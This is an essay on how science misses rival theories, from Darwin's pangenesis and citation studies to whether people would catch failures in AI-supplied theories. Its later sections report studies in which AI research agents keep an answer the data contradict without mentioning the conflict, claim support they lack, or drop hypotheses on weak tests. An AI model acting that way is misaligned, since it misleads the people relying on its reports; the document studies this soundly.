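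One of Stanford's main cases is *pangenesis*, the theory of heredity that Charles Darwin published in 1868. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, or gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the offspring. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Stanford argues that Darwin missed a whole class of explanations, in which parent and child resemble each other because of a common cause. On Darwin's theory, the mother's hand helps to produce the child's hand, whereas on a common-cause theory the two hands are alike only because both grew from the same inherited material.

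Darwin's cousin Francis Galton proposed a theory of heredity in the 1870s. According to Ruhmkorff's summary, he did not consider that the effect of one unit of heredity might depend on the others. The German biologist August Weismann later assumed that the hereditary material is divided among cells as the body develops. He did not think of a way for cells to specialise and still keep a complete copy, as nearly all of them do.

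### Did Darwin fail to think of it?

*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* raises the question of what it means for scientists to fail to conceive a relevant theory. The answer is unclear in Darwin's case. A biologist who had done experiments for him later wrote that Darwin knew the common-cause idea was a logical possibility and hoped to rule it out by experiment. The biologist wrote this after Weismann had made the idea famous, so hindsight may have affected his account. If the account is right, Darwin had the bare idea but not a worked-out theory.

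It is also doubtful that a common-cause theory fitted the evidence, as Darwin saw it, as well as pangenesis did. He believed that parents pass on the effects of using or not using a part of the body. Pangenesis explains this easily, because a changed part would shed changed gemmules. A common-cause theory does not, so Darwin would have had to question whether such effects are inherited before he had reason to prefer it.

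Gregor Mendel published part of what Darwin needed in 1866, two years before Darwin published pangenesis, but hardly anyone recognised the importance of Mendel's experiments on peas until 1900. Mendel did not say what the hereditary material was or how it builds a body, so he did not have a full rival to pangenesis. Still, biologists would have been closer to one if they had paid attention to his work.

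Biologists were cautious about pangenesis even when they had no better theory. *Presume It Not* (2017) re-examines the case and argues that biologists have long known how risky it is to accept a theory because it is the best explanation available. Darwin called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis". In 1871 Galton tested it by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours, assuming that gemmules travel in the blood. The offspring showed no sign of the donors' colours. Darwin replied that he had never said the gemmules were in the blood, so, for the reason Duhem gave, the test did not refute the theory. But it made Galton doubt pangenesis before he had worked out his own theory.

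### Are there always more theories to find?

The philosopher Votsis objects that three theories of heredity are too small a sample to support a conclusion about science in general. Ruhmkorff objects, more seriously, that Stanford's cases may show that individual scientists are bad at thinking of alternatives, but not that there are usually alternatives left to think of. In Ruhmkorff's comparison, people may be bad at spotting tigers, but that does not mean there is probably a tiger nearby.

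Stanford's choice of cases adds to the problem. He studied successive theories of the same subject, so at most one of them could be true by present standards. He also looked only at theories that scientists later replaced. He could not have used current theories, because nobody knows whether they have unconceived alternatives, but leaving them out may make failure look more common than it is.

Ruhmkorff thinks the historical cases support a more modest claim, that when scientists replace an accepted theory, the new one is much more likely to be one nobody had conceived when they accepted the old one than one they had considered and rejected. The history Stanford describes is compatible with each subject having only a few serious alternatives or an unlimited number. If there are only a few, past failures are encouraging, because each one leaves fewer wrong theories to try. If the number is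 unlimited, the same failures suggest that current theories will fail too.

Even the modest claim has exceptions. Christiaan Huygens published a wave theory of light in 1690, but most eighteenth-century physicists preferred Newton's particle theory, and the wave theory was widely accepted only in the nineteenth century. Ruhmkorff limits the claim to fully developed theories, and a defender could say that Huygens's theory was less developed than the version that was eventually accepted. With that restriction the claim is plausible, and it is enough to show that a false theory often can't be exposed until someone thinks of a better one.

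Ruhmkorff also admits that nobody has shown that unconceived alternatives to current theories are improbable. A client who knows that an investment manager succeeds with 999 out of 1,000 portfolios can reasonably trust the manager, even without knowing which one will fail. We have no comparable reason for confidence in a scientific community, because nobody knows how often such communities have considered every serious theory.

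### Would more scientists, or a crisis, find the missing theory?

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, two other critics of Stanford, argue that a scientific community can think of alternatives that individual scientists miss. As Ruhmkorff reports, Stanford's main cases cover only about 25 years, a period when few people worked on heredity, and other scientists thought of the alternatives fairly soon. Modern science has many more people and has had much more time.

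Stanford answered that the range of serious theories seems to have no definite limit, so a longer search may never exhaust it. Ruhmkorff rightly objects that Stanford gave little evidence for this. But the critics must also assume that additional scientists explore additional ideas. If ten thousand people learn the same methods from the same textbooks, they may search only a little more widely than a hundred would. Forber and Godfrey-Smith are right that Stanford cannot assume modern communities fail as often as Darwin and Galton did, but the number of scientists alone is not enough to tell how much better they do.

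Kuhn would answer that crisis makes people generate alternatives. Galton is a small example, since he developed his own theory after pangenesis failed his test. Physicists in the 1920s are a better example, because they replaced the failing old quantum theory within a few years.

However, a crisis cannot help if nobody has noticed the anomaly, as with the energeticists before Gouy. And although a crisis gives people a reason to look for a better theory, it doesn't give them the means to find one. Einstein's theory of gravitation relied on a geometry of curved space that Bernhard Riemann outlined in 1854 but that was not published until 1868. Astronomers in 1859 would have had great difficulty writing that theory down, no matter how alarmed they were about Mercury.

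### Who enters a field when its leader dies?

A community can also lack a usable rival theory because it neglects ideas that somebody already has. Neglect is easier to study than a failure to think of a theory, since there is often a record of the neglected ideas and the people who held them.

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They identified 12,935 leading researchers, of whom 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61.

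To define the subfields, the researchers took papers that each star had published in the last five years of life as the last-named author, who is normally the head of the laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm found other articles on the same topic by comparing titles, abstracts and keywords. This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a star, which the researchers compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

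After a star's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Most of this increase came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. The number of papers by non-collaborators that eventually ranked among the most-cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent.

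The stars probably did not use formal power to keep these outsiders away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on panels assessing grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge an eminent figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent where the star had been cited more than the median and by about 4 per cent elsewhere. This fits their explanation, but subfields with more eminent stars may differ in other ways.

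The outsiders drew on more recent research and rarely built on the star's work, but they mostly addressed the subfield's existing questions and did not overturn its accepted views. They also did not publish more in total, so they were moving effort from other subjects. The study is therefore good evidence that a prominent scientist's presence can keep useful approaches out of a field, but weak evidence about rival paradigms. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies had found little support for the belief that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. Their study also cannot detect theories that nobody had conceived.

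### Does a larger field change its mind more slowly?

If additional scientists reliably brought new ideas to prominence, the leading papers in a large field should change at least as fast as those in a small one. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found the opposite in a study of about 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014. They compared years in which a field published few papers with years in which it published many:

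| Papers published in the field that year | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 13% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranking did not change. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 0.1 per cent of papers received 1.5 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

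Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers who cannot keep up may judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which encourages authors to stay close to those papers. New ideas may also arrive so quickly that none holds people's attention long enough to spread. In small fields, papers that reached the top 0.1 per cent by citations typically took about nine years to do so. In the largest fields, papers typically got there in less than a year or not at all.

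The cause is uncertain, however. Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement that fields may grow because they have found a productive set of ideas, and that age might explain both the growth and the stable rankings. They found that a field's size matters even after allowing for the passage of time, but they could not rule out the alternative. Rankings can also stay stable while theories change. The most-cited paper in molecular biology has held its place since 1982, but it describes a way to measure small amounts of protein, so biologists could have kept citing it even if their theories had changed completely.

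The study is mainly about neglect, because it measures how much attention published papers get. Chu and Evans also think that overload discourages people from developing unusual ideas, but citation data don't cover ideas that were never written up.

### Keeping a minority at work

Even when scientists know of a rival, they may all choose to work on the theory that looks better. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher used a mathematical model to ask how a community should divide its effort and whether its members have any reason to divide it that way.

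Some invented numbers illustrate his argument. Suppose theory A has a 0.6 chance of being right, theory B has 0.3, and there is a 0.1 chance that neither is. A theory succeeds only if it is right and enough people work on it. With n people, A succeeds with probability 0.6 × n/(n + 10), and B with probability 0.3 × n/(n + 10). For a community of 100 people:

- If all 100 work on A, the chance of success is 0.55.
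- If 60 work on A and 40 on B, it is 0.75, which is about as high as it can be.

People who each want to work on the most probable theory will all choose A. Suppose instead that they want credit, and that everyone working on the successful theory has an equal chance of getting it. Once A is crowded enough, a newcomer has a better chance of credit by joining B. With these numbers, people stop switching when 70 work on A and 30 on B, and the community's chance of success is again 0.75. Kitcher concluded that a desire for personal credit can serve the community better than a desire only to work on the most probable theory.

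Kitcher's model assumes that scientists already have the rival theory and can estimate its chances. In the example, there is a 0.1 chance that neither A nor B is right, and no division of effort between them helps in that case. Some scientists would have to stop working on both and look for another theory, with no way of estimating their chance of finding one.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a different risk, that a community abandons a good idea after some misleading results. In his simulations, scientists choose between an established treatment and a new one, share their results with some of their colleagues and switch to whichever treatment looks better. If they all decide the new one is worse, nobody tries it again, so nobody discovers the mistake.

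A rough calculation shows why sharing results can be harmful. If the new treatment cures 60 per cent of patients, a laboratory that tries it on ten patients has about a 17 per cent chance of seeing four or fewer recover. If ten laboratories all rely on whichever one reports first, the chance that all ten are misled is also about 17 per cent. If each runs its own trial of ten patients, that chance falls to about one in 60 million.

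Zollman found that communities whose members shared results with fewer colleagues settled on the better treatment more often, though they took longer. Scientists who began with very strong opinions had a similar effect, because they kept testing an idea that others had dropped. His example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in stomach tissue, apparently because it used an unsuitable stain, and most researchers lost interest until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the theory in the 1980s. In later simulations, other researchers found that limited sharing helps only when the problem is hard, for example when the two treatments differ very little.

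Both models support keeping some people working on a less popular theory, much as Feyerabend recommended, but neither explains where that theory comes from.

### Which rivals win?

Kuhn's account leaves open whether the better rival wins once several exist. Sterman (1982) used a computer simulation in *The Growth of Knowledge* to check whether the causes Kuhn described would produce the cycle he described. That model had no competing paradigms. Sterman and Wittenberg (1993) added them in *Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution*.

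They gave each paradigm a fixed explanatory power, C, and assumed that its puzzles get harder as scientists solve more of them:

- difficulty of new puzzles = number of puzzles solved / C

Scientists treat a puzzle as an anomaly if it goes unsolved for long enough, and they wait longer when they are more confident in the paradigm. Anomalies lower their confidence and solved puzzles raise it. Paradigms attract more recruits when they have more members and those members are more confident. New paradigms appear at random, most often when scientists are working on anomalies and least often during ordinary puzzle-solving. Each new paradigm starts with five members.

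Sterman and Wittenberg analysed 57 runs of 2,000 simulated years each. Of the 1,026 paradigms they counted, 350 became dominant at some point. Whether a new paradigm became dominant depended mainly on how confident scientists were in the existing dominant one and on how many other new paradigms it competed with. The new paradigm's explanatory power had no statistically significant effect.

By their fitted formula, a new paradigm of average power has about a 65 per cent chance of becoming dominant if confidence in the dominant paradigm is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and there are no other newcomers. One other newcomer reduces this to about 30 per cent. With no other newcomers, raising the new paradigm's power from 200 to 800, the maximum, increases its chance only from 62 to 71 per cent.

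In one run, two paradigms appeared four years apart. The later one had 13 per cent more explanatory power, and for a few years the two had equal numbers of members. But scientists in the earlier one had solved more puzzles and were more confident, so they attracted more recruits and solved still more puzzles, and their paradigm eventually took over.

Explanatory power did affect how long a successful paradigm lasted, but so did the circumstances in which it appeared. A paradigm that appeared in a deep crisis gained members so quickly that they soon reached its hard problems, and it often collapsed early. One that appeared while most scientists were still fairly confident in the old theory grew slowly and had time to develop. This suggests that waiting for a severe crisis before developing a rival could be a mistake.

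The simulation cannot show that real science works this way. Sterman and Wittenberg assumed that success attracts recruits and that recruits bring more success, so small early advantages were bound to grow. In their formula, a paradigm's power also matters little at first, because a new paradigm has solved few puzzles and the remaining ones are easy whether C is high or low. Real scientists can sometimes recognise a powerful theory early, as when Einstein's calculation for Mercury impressed people before his theory had many followers.

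All 676 losing paradigms in Sterman and Wittenberg's simulation had already been proposed, so the finding about explanatory power concerns rivals that scientists neglected or abandoned. They assumed, following Kuhn, that new rivals are more likely to appear when scientists work on anomalies, so their results cannot count as evidence that a crisis produces the missing theory.

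## Would people notice an anomaly in a theory supplied by an AI system?

In the cases so far, people had worked out the theory themselves before it failed. Astronomers who puzzled over Mercury knew how Newton's law worked and could redo the calculation. AI systems now give people predictions, formulas and explanations that nobody has worked out by hand. An *AI-supplied theory* is an explanatory or predictive theory that an AI system mainly produced and that people have not derived independently. If such a theory is false and has no rival, people may have trouble finding the fault.

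### What AI systems now supply

Some AI systems make predictions within a problem that people have set. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and GNoME proposes crystals that should be stable. More general systems find their own route to an answer. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) gives two examples. The computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 solved in a few hours a combinatorics problem he had worked on for weeks. An OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane.

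Other systems propose hypotheses. *The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of cooperating language models that generates a research idea, searches the literature, analyses data and drafts a paper. The team used it in fields from astrophysics to medicine and asked experts to judge the results. Other programs fit laws to data by searching through possible formulas. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that such programs have recovered known physical laws, typically using strong assumptions that their designers built in.

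Few of these results are theories in Kuhn's sense. A predicted protein shape is a single result, like the predicted position of a planet. A fitted law comes closer, and so does a trained system that people rely on for predictions across a whole subject, because observations can contradict either. A hypothesis from Denario is more like a proposed solution to a puzzle. No AI-supplied theory seems to have become a community's paradigm yet, and Jeannot calls AI's capacity for paradigm shifts unproven. The question is therefore partly about the future, and most of the evidence is indirect.

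A proof assistant is a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If a proof passes, no measurement can contradict it. The formal statement may still fail to express what people meant, or people may apply the theorem to something that does not satisfy its axioms. For example, eclipse photographs of bent starlight helped to refute the belief that physical space obeys Euclid's axioms, but they did not refute his theorems. Mathematics is also the one subject where simple falsification works. The OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture by producing counterexamples, and mathematicians could give up the conjecture without having a rival to replace it.

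### Noticing, blaming and judging

People who depend on an AI-supplied theory have three tasks if it goes wrong:

- noticing that a prediction has failed
- telling whether the theory or an auxiliary assumption is at fault
- judging whether the failure is serious

People can often notice an anomaly by comparing a theory's forecasts with data. Suppose an AI system gives a range for each of 100 future measurements and claims that each measurement has a 90% chance of falling inside its range. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can count how many fall outside. If the claim is right and the errors are independent, 20 or more will fall outside in only about one in 500 such sets.

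But the clerk can count only what somebody decided to forecast and measure. Early users of the nitric oxide test measured the one quantity that made oxygen look like ordinary air. People need some understanding of the subject to choose other measurements, and in cases like Brownian motion they may also need a rival theory to know which measurements matter.

Assigning blame for an anomaly usually takes more understanding than noticing it. Adams could find the mistake in Laplace's account of the moon because Laplace had written out the steps. A neural network contains millions of fitted numbers, and no single number corresponds to an assumption that people could check. People can still repeat the measurement with another instrument, or train a second copy of the system on different data and see whether it makes the same error. These checks can rule out the instrument or the training data as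 the cause, but they do not identify the mistaken idea, if there is one. A rival theory would help, because its success shifts blame from the auxiliary assumptions to the original theory.

How serious an anomaly is depends on what people want the theory for. An engineer can judge it by the consequences of the errors, without having a rival theory or understanding the current one. It is harder for a scientist to tell whether the theory is fundamentally wrong. Even astronomers who understood Newton's law thoroughly could not tell from the size of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that the law was fundamentally wrong. A rival theory is most valuable for the scientist's judgment.

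### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a system that predicts well and tested what else it had learned. They simulated planets moving under Newton's laws in ten million solar systems, then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen.

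They next trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. For our own solar system they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces as examples, and the model predicted the rest badly. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a formula-searching program to find the law that best described the model's predictions. Across five samples of solar systems they got five different laws, all wrong. Three left out distance, and one made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses. As a check, they ran the same procedure on a model that had received the true masses, velocities and relative positions, and recovered Newton's law every time.

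Vafa and colleagues found this by asking about force, a quantity that matters because of Newton's theory, and they knew the right answer because they had used Newton's laws to create the data. Checking forecasts of ordinary orbits would not have revealed it. No rival theory was needed to see that something was wrong, although the case looks like support for Feyerabend because a known theory suggested the test. Five samples of the same simulated universe should obey one law of gravity, so the disagreement among the five formulas was enough to discredit them, much as contradictions in the old quantum theory discredited it before Heisenberg.

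A sceptic could fairly object that the model did not predict force until its designers trained it to, so the formulas describe what it learned from that extra training and cannot reveal a false belief about gravity that it already had. The experiment still shows that accurate forecasts of one quantity are poor evidence that a system will handle a related quantity correctly.

The model's accuracy was also coarser than 99.99 per cent suggests, because it rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 steps, each about 2.1 million kilometres wide. Mercury's unexplained motion shifts its closest point to the sun by about 9,600 kilometres a century, so it would take more than 20,000 years to cover one step. A finer grid would remove this limit, but people satisfied with 99.99 per cent would have had no reason to ask for one, whereas Le Verrier was dissatisfied with an error of 16 seconds.

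Liu and colleagues then showed that changes to the design could prevent the failure. They gave the transformer coordinates as continuous values instead of dividing them into separate steps, added noise to its training data so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions it could use. With a long history, the model fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of force, as Newton's theory requires.

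Both versions can predict a lone planet's orbit. Their predictions should differ if something disturbs the planet, because a fitted ellipse does not include the effect of a new force. To see the difference, people would have to think of disturbing the planet. Liu and colleagues tried a short history because they already knew that Newton's laws need only the current position and velocity. Researchers studying a subject with no accepted theory would not have known which change to make.

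### Why an anomaly might go unnoticed

The people who noticed anomalies in the past had usually spent years learning what to expect. Hahn and Strassmann were surprised by their "radium" because they were expert chemists. Jeannot fears that if an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions will train fewer students, and there will eventually be too few experts to correct the systems. Jeannot compares the result to chess, where grandmasters cannot always explain an engine's move but trust it because the engine wins. This trust is safer in chess than it would be in science, because a bad move eventually loses the game, while a false theory can go on succeeding wherever people happen to check it. The warning about training is a forecast, though, and Jeannot offers no figures showing that the decline has begun.

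A second worry is that the same system may supply the theory and also prepare the data, and so filter out anomalies before people can notice them. Crookes's fogged photographic plates were a sign of X-rays. A program that discarded fogged plates as defective would have hidden that sign from everyone.

An experiment on rule-finding shows how much the choice of data matters. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of the 29 participants got it right on their first attempt, and 21 eventually found it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), the rule is that all three numbers are even, and an AI system chooses the examples. Suppose a participant thinks the numbers go up by two.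 In one condition the system shows triples that fit this idea, such as 8-10-12, and in another it shows triples that break it, such as 2-8-14. Both triples obey the true rule, but only the second is an anomaly for the participant. A participant who sees only triples like the first has no data that could expose the mistake, however carefully they reason.

AI systems can also patch a theory so easily that its errors never accumulate. Mercury's excess motion is only 0.43 arcseconds a year. If astronomers had used a system that refitted Mercury's orbit to the latest observations every year, the excess would never have moved the perihelion more than half an arcsecond from its predicted place, and the tables would have looked excellent. Le Verrier found the excess because he held Newton's law fixed and compared it with observations from many decades. Astronomers using the system could still have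 found it by recording the yearly corrections and noticing that they always went in the same direction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that AI systems keep records of anomalies. To help people notice anomalies like Mercury's, the systems should record repairs too.

The last worry is that AI narrows research, so fewer people work on alternatives. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised this concern in 2024, warning that scientists who rely on AI may produce more and understand less. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by James Evans and colleagues as confirmation that machine learning is narrowing the hypotheses scientists pursue. In that study of about 41 million papers, those using AI spanned a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower than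 the rest.

Five per cent is a modest difference, and a narrower range of topics need not mean a narrower range of theories. Researchers also choose machine learning where data are plentiful, so the subject, rather than the AI, may explain some of the narrowing. The researchers in these papers mostly used AI to find patterns, and systems that choose their own hypotheses could have a larger or smaller effect.

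AI tools might also hide disagreement. In *Puzzles to Paradigms*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed scientific work that people share with AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) and sorted it using Kuhn's categories. Under "anomaly evaluation" they list systems that review papers and assess whether ideas are new, so they use the term more broadly than Kuhn did. They warn that such systems may favour majority opinion and handle contested claims poorly. Gouy's argument about Brownian motion was a minority view for years, and a summary that gave only the prevailing explanation would have left it out.

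### Do AI agents revise a hypothesis when the data contradict it?

People would have less need to notice anomalies unaided if the agents reported them reliably. Ríos-García and colleagues examined more than 25,000 runs in which agents worked on tasks in eight scientific domains, including identifying unknown ions and working out the structure of a molecule. They labelled the steps in each record as hypotheses, tests, evidence or changes of belief. In 68 per cent of the records, an agent obtained a result and went on without using it. The agent never revised a belief in 71 per cent, and it revised one because of a refutation in only 26 per cent.

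An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to refute, so the other 74 per cent are not all failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, also did the labelling. All three models are now old. But the rate of unused evidence was still 60 per cent in the tasks that most required agents to test hypotheses, where ignoring a result is hardest to excuse.

A more recent experiment used newer models and controlled what the right response was. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, took 18 questions that agents could answer from data on which genes are active in individual cells. They made altered copies of each dataset. Some removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting a gene. Others reversed it, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell, so that the data now supported a different answer. They checked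 every alteration with a statistic chosen in advance. Each agent in the table ran three times on each version:

| Model | Correct with original data | Correct with no data | Followed reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% |

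The agents could answer most questions without any data, so a correct answer was weak evidence that they had used the data. When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents reported in 35 per cent of runs that the data could not settle the question, but they still gave the original answer in 84 per cent of those runs. In one run, an agent reported that the gene PECAM1 was not in the dataset and then chose it as its answer.

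Zhang and Li suspected that what the models had learned in training was interfering with their use of the data. In ten of the tasks, they replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to chance, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed data rose from 58 to 93 per cent. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but often did not follow it when they recognised the gene. This counts against Jeannot's claim that AI systems are free from the confirmation biases that make whole communities miss promising directions.

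A defender of the agents could borrow Kuhn's argument for patience. Biologists know a great deal about these genes, so one dataset that contradicts that knowledge is probably faulty, and it may be reasonable to keep the accepted answer. Failing to report the conflict is much less reasonable, but in most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer after a reversal, they never mentioned a conflict. A person who read only the answer would not know there was an anomaly to investigate.

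Zhang and Li also required each agent to state whether the data supported its answer, and this statement was a better signal. When the data were reversed, agents claimed full support in 84 per cent of the runs where their answer followed the data, but in only 13 per cent of the runs where they kept the original answer. People could catch many of the conflicts by asking this question and reading the reply.

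Studies of longer projects describe similar behaviour. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents made 105 attempts at open research problems, and no attempt fully met the standard that scientists had set. An inspection of 64 attempts found agents that accepted results despite contrary evidence, or recorded a shortfall and carried on. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence to more hypotheses without explicitly updating a belief in between. When researchers had the agent assign probabilities to its hypotheses, they could not tell whether the highly rated ones deserved their ratings or had just never faced a severe test.

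Better design may help. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes a system that writes its hypotheses as explicit causal models, derives predictions from them and revises them after each round of experiments. In three domains, it predicted more accurately than ordinary agents and needed fewer experiments. Explicit hypotheses may also be easier for people to check than a long record of an agent's reasoning.

### What people still have on their side

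When an AI system supplies a theory, people usually still have the older theories it replaces and can use them as rivals, as with Newton's laws and the orbit model. Even an older theory that is less accurate overall can be useful, because a region where the two theories disagree is a good place to take a measurement. People are least protected against missing an anomaly in subjects where they never had a good theory, which are also the subjects where they have the most to gain from an AI system.

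A laboratory can also store a copy of the system and its predictions before the data exist, so that nobody can patch the theory to fit the data. A separate group can then collect the data without using the system to clean them. This takes less effort than building a rival theory, and it does not require anyone to understand the system's theory. It works only for the quantities that people choose to predict.

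Experts also still catch errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

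The agents handled the programming and ran hundreds of experiments, but they made mistakes in reasoning about the results. One tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents also dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, based on small tests whose data weren't good enough to reject them. Zhang and Li's agents often made the opposite mistake of keeping an answer that the data contradicted.

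The agents had access to AI reviewers, which noticed the problem. One review pointed out that six hand-designed statistics could not establish the agent's general conclusion. But it also raised many minor complaints, and the agent treated all the criticisms as about equally important. In about fifteen rounds of self-review, none of which recommended acceptance, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims without rethinking the method. Their difficulty was in judging how serious the flaw was, which the human experts did better.

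This is encouraging evidence about experts, but it comes from an easy case. It covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also spent months on the same questions, so they could compare the agents' answers with their own. Nguyen's objection did not depend on having a rival answer, because anyone trained in research can see that a few failures do not prove a general claim. But the papers were visibly poor, and a false theory that predicted almost everything correctly would be a much harder test.

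None of these studies gave people a false theory from an AI system and recorded whether they noticed when it failed. The Wason-style experiment comes closest, but there the AI system supplied the data and the participants supplied the hypothesis. For a more direct test, researchers could simulate a world whose true law they know and give participants an AI-supplied formula that works in most of that world but fails in part of it. Some participants would also receive a rival formula, and some would see only data that the system had cleaned. The researchers could then record separately who noticed the failure, what they blamed, and whether they stopped relying on the formula. Until someone runs such a test, claims about how people would respond are based on analogy with older science and on tests of the AI systems themselves.

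### Could AI systems supply the missing rivals?

If a false theory survives because nobody has thought of a better one, AI systems might help by generating alternatives. Mabrok (2026) proposes several such systems in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*. One would match abandoned theories with current problems, another would look for patterns among the anomalies of different fields, and a third would develop alternative accounts of a subject from different starting assumptions. Mabrok also suggests AI reviewers that question whether a field is using the right framework.

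Matching old ideas to new problems is the most plausible of these. Biologists overlooked Mendel's work for over thirty years, and an AI system trained on everything published could have drawn attention to it. This would recover a neglected theory, but it would not produce one that nobody had written down.

Some AI agents already work with several hypotheses at once. In *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026), an agent keeps a list of competing accounts, each with a next step and a result that would refute it. The agent moves an account to a ruled-out list after two of its predictions are contradicted. This rule encourages real tests, but it is close to simple falsification. It would have ruled out Newtonian physics by 1747, when its predictions for the speed of sound and the motion of the moon's perigee had both failed. The rule may still suit a setting where agents can trust their readings and few auxiliary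 assumptions could explain a failed prediction.

A list of rivals is also dangerous if the system treats it as complete. Suppose two theories start out equally probable, and an observation has a probability of 0.001 under one and 0.0001 under the other. If the system considers only these two, the first ends up with a probability of 0.91, even though it predicted the observation very badly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns about this and says that a system must allow for the possibility that all its current models are inadequate, which is the catch-all again. Adding more rivals to the list does not remove that possibility.

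A system that can easily generate rival theories will also produce some that fit a known anomaly by chance. If a wrong formula has a one-in-twenty chance of fitting the anomaly, about 50 out of 1,000 wrong formulas will fit it. As with Hall's law of gravity, a formula would need to be tested against observations that weren't used to make it.

### Rivals from similar systems

The strongest objection is that an AI system learns from existing science and may inherit its limits. Mabrok calls this the bootstrap paradox and replies that AI systems inherit the content of science without the social pressures that keep scientists loyal to it. They have no careers to protect, and the texts they learn from include failed predictions and forgotten alternatives. But in the experiment with hidden gene names, agents still tended to keep the accepted answer when they recognised the gene, which suggests that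 social pressure is not the only reason for keeping an accepted theory. Mabrok concedes that AI could entrench current theories by making work within them more productive.

Using several systems helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of ten systems has an 80 per cent chance of missing the right theory. All ten will miss it about 11 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but 80 per cent of the time if they all fail in the same cases.

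Current systems seem to fail in similar ways. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same faults. The original researchers also noted that the Claude agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, which shows that the agents are competent but not that they supply ideas people would overlook. Zhang and Li asked a Claude model and a GPT model to grade the runs with reversed data. In nearly nine comparisons out of ten, each gave a run that ignored the reversed data a higher score than one that followed it. The instructions were partly at fault, since both graders had the original answer as their key. Both did much better when Zhang and Li asked them to judge whether the answer rested on the data. So some shared blind spots come from how people use the systems, and people can correct those.

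The most direct test of whether an AI system can conceive a new theory is to train it only on what people knew before a past discovery. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with a small language model and texts that place the earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced phrases about a moving earth, but the paper denies that it reasoned its way to a sun-centred system. The model had hardly learned the old theory either. Only 3.3 per cent of its outputs were earth-centred, and this fell to 1.9 per cent after further training on earth-centred astronomy. The study also used a larger ready-made model, but this was no fairer a test because such models learn from modern text.

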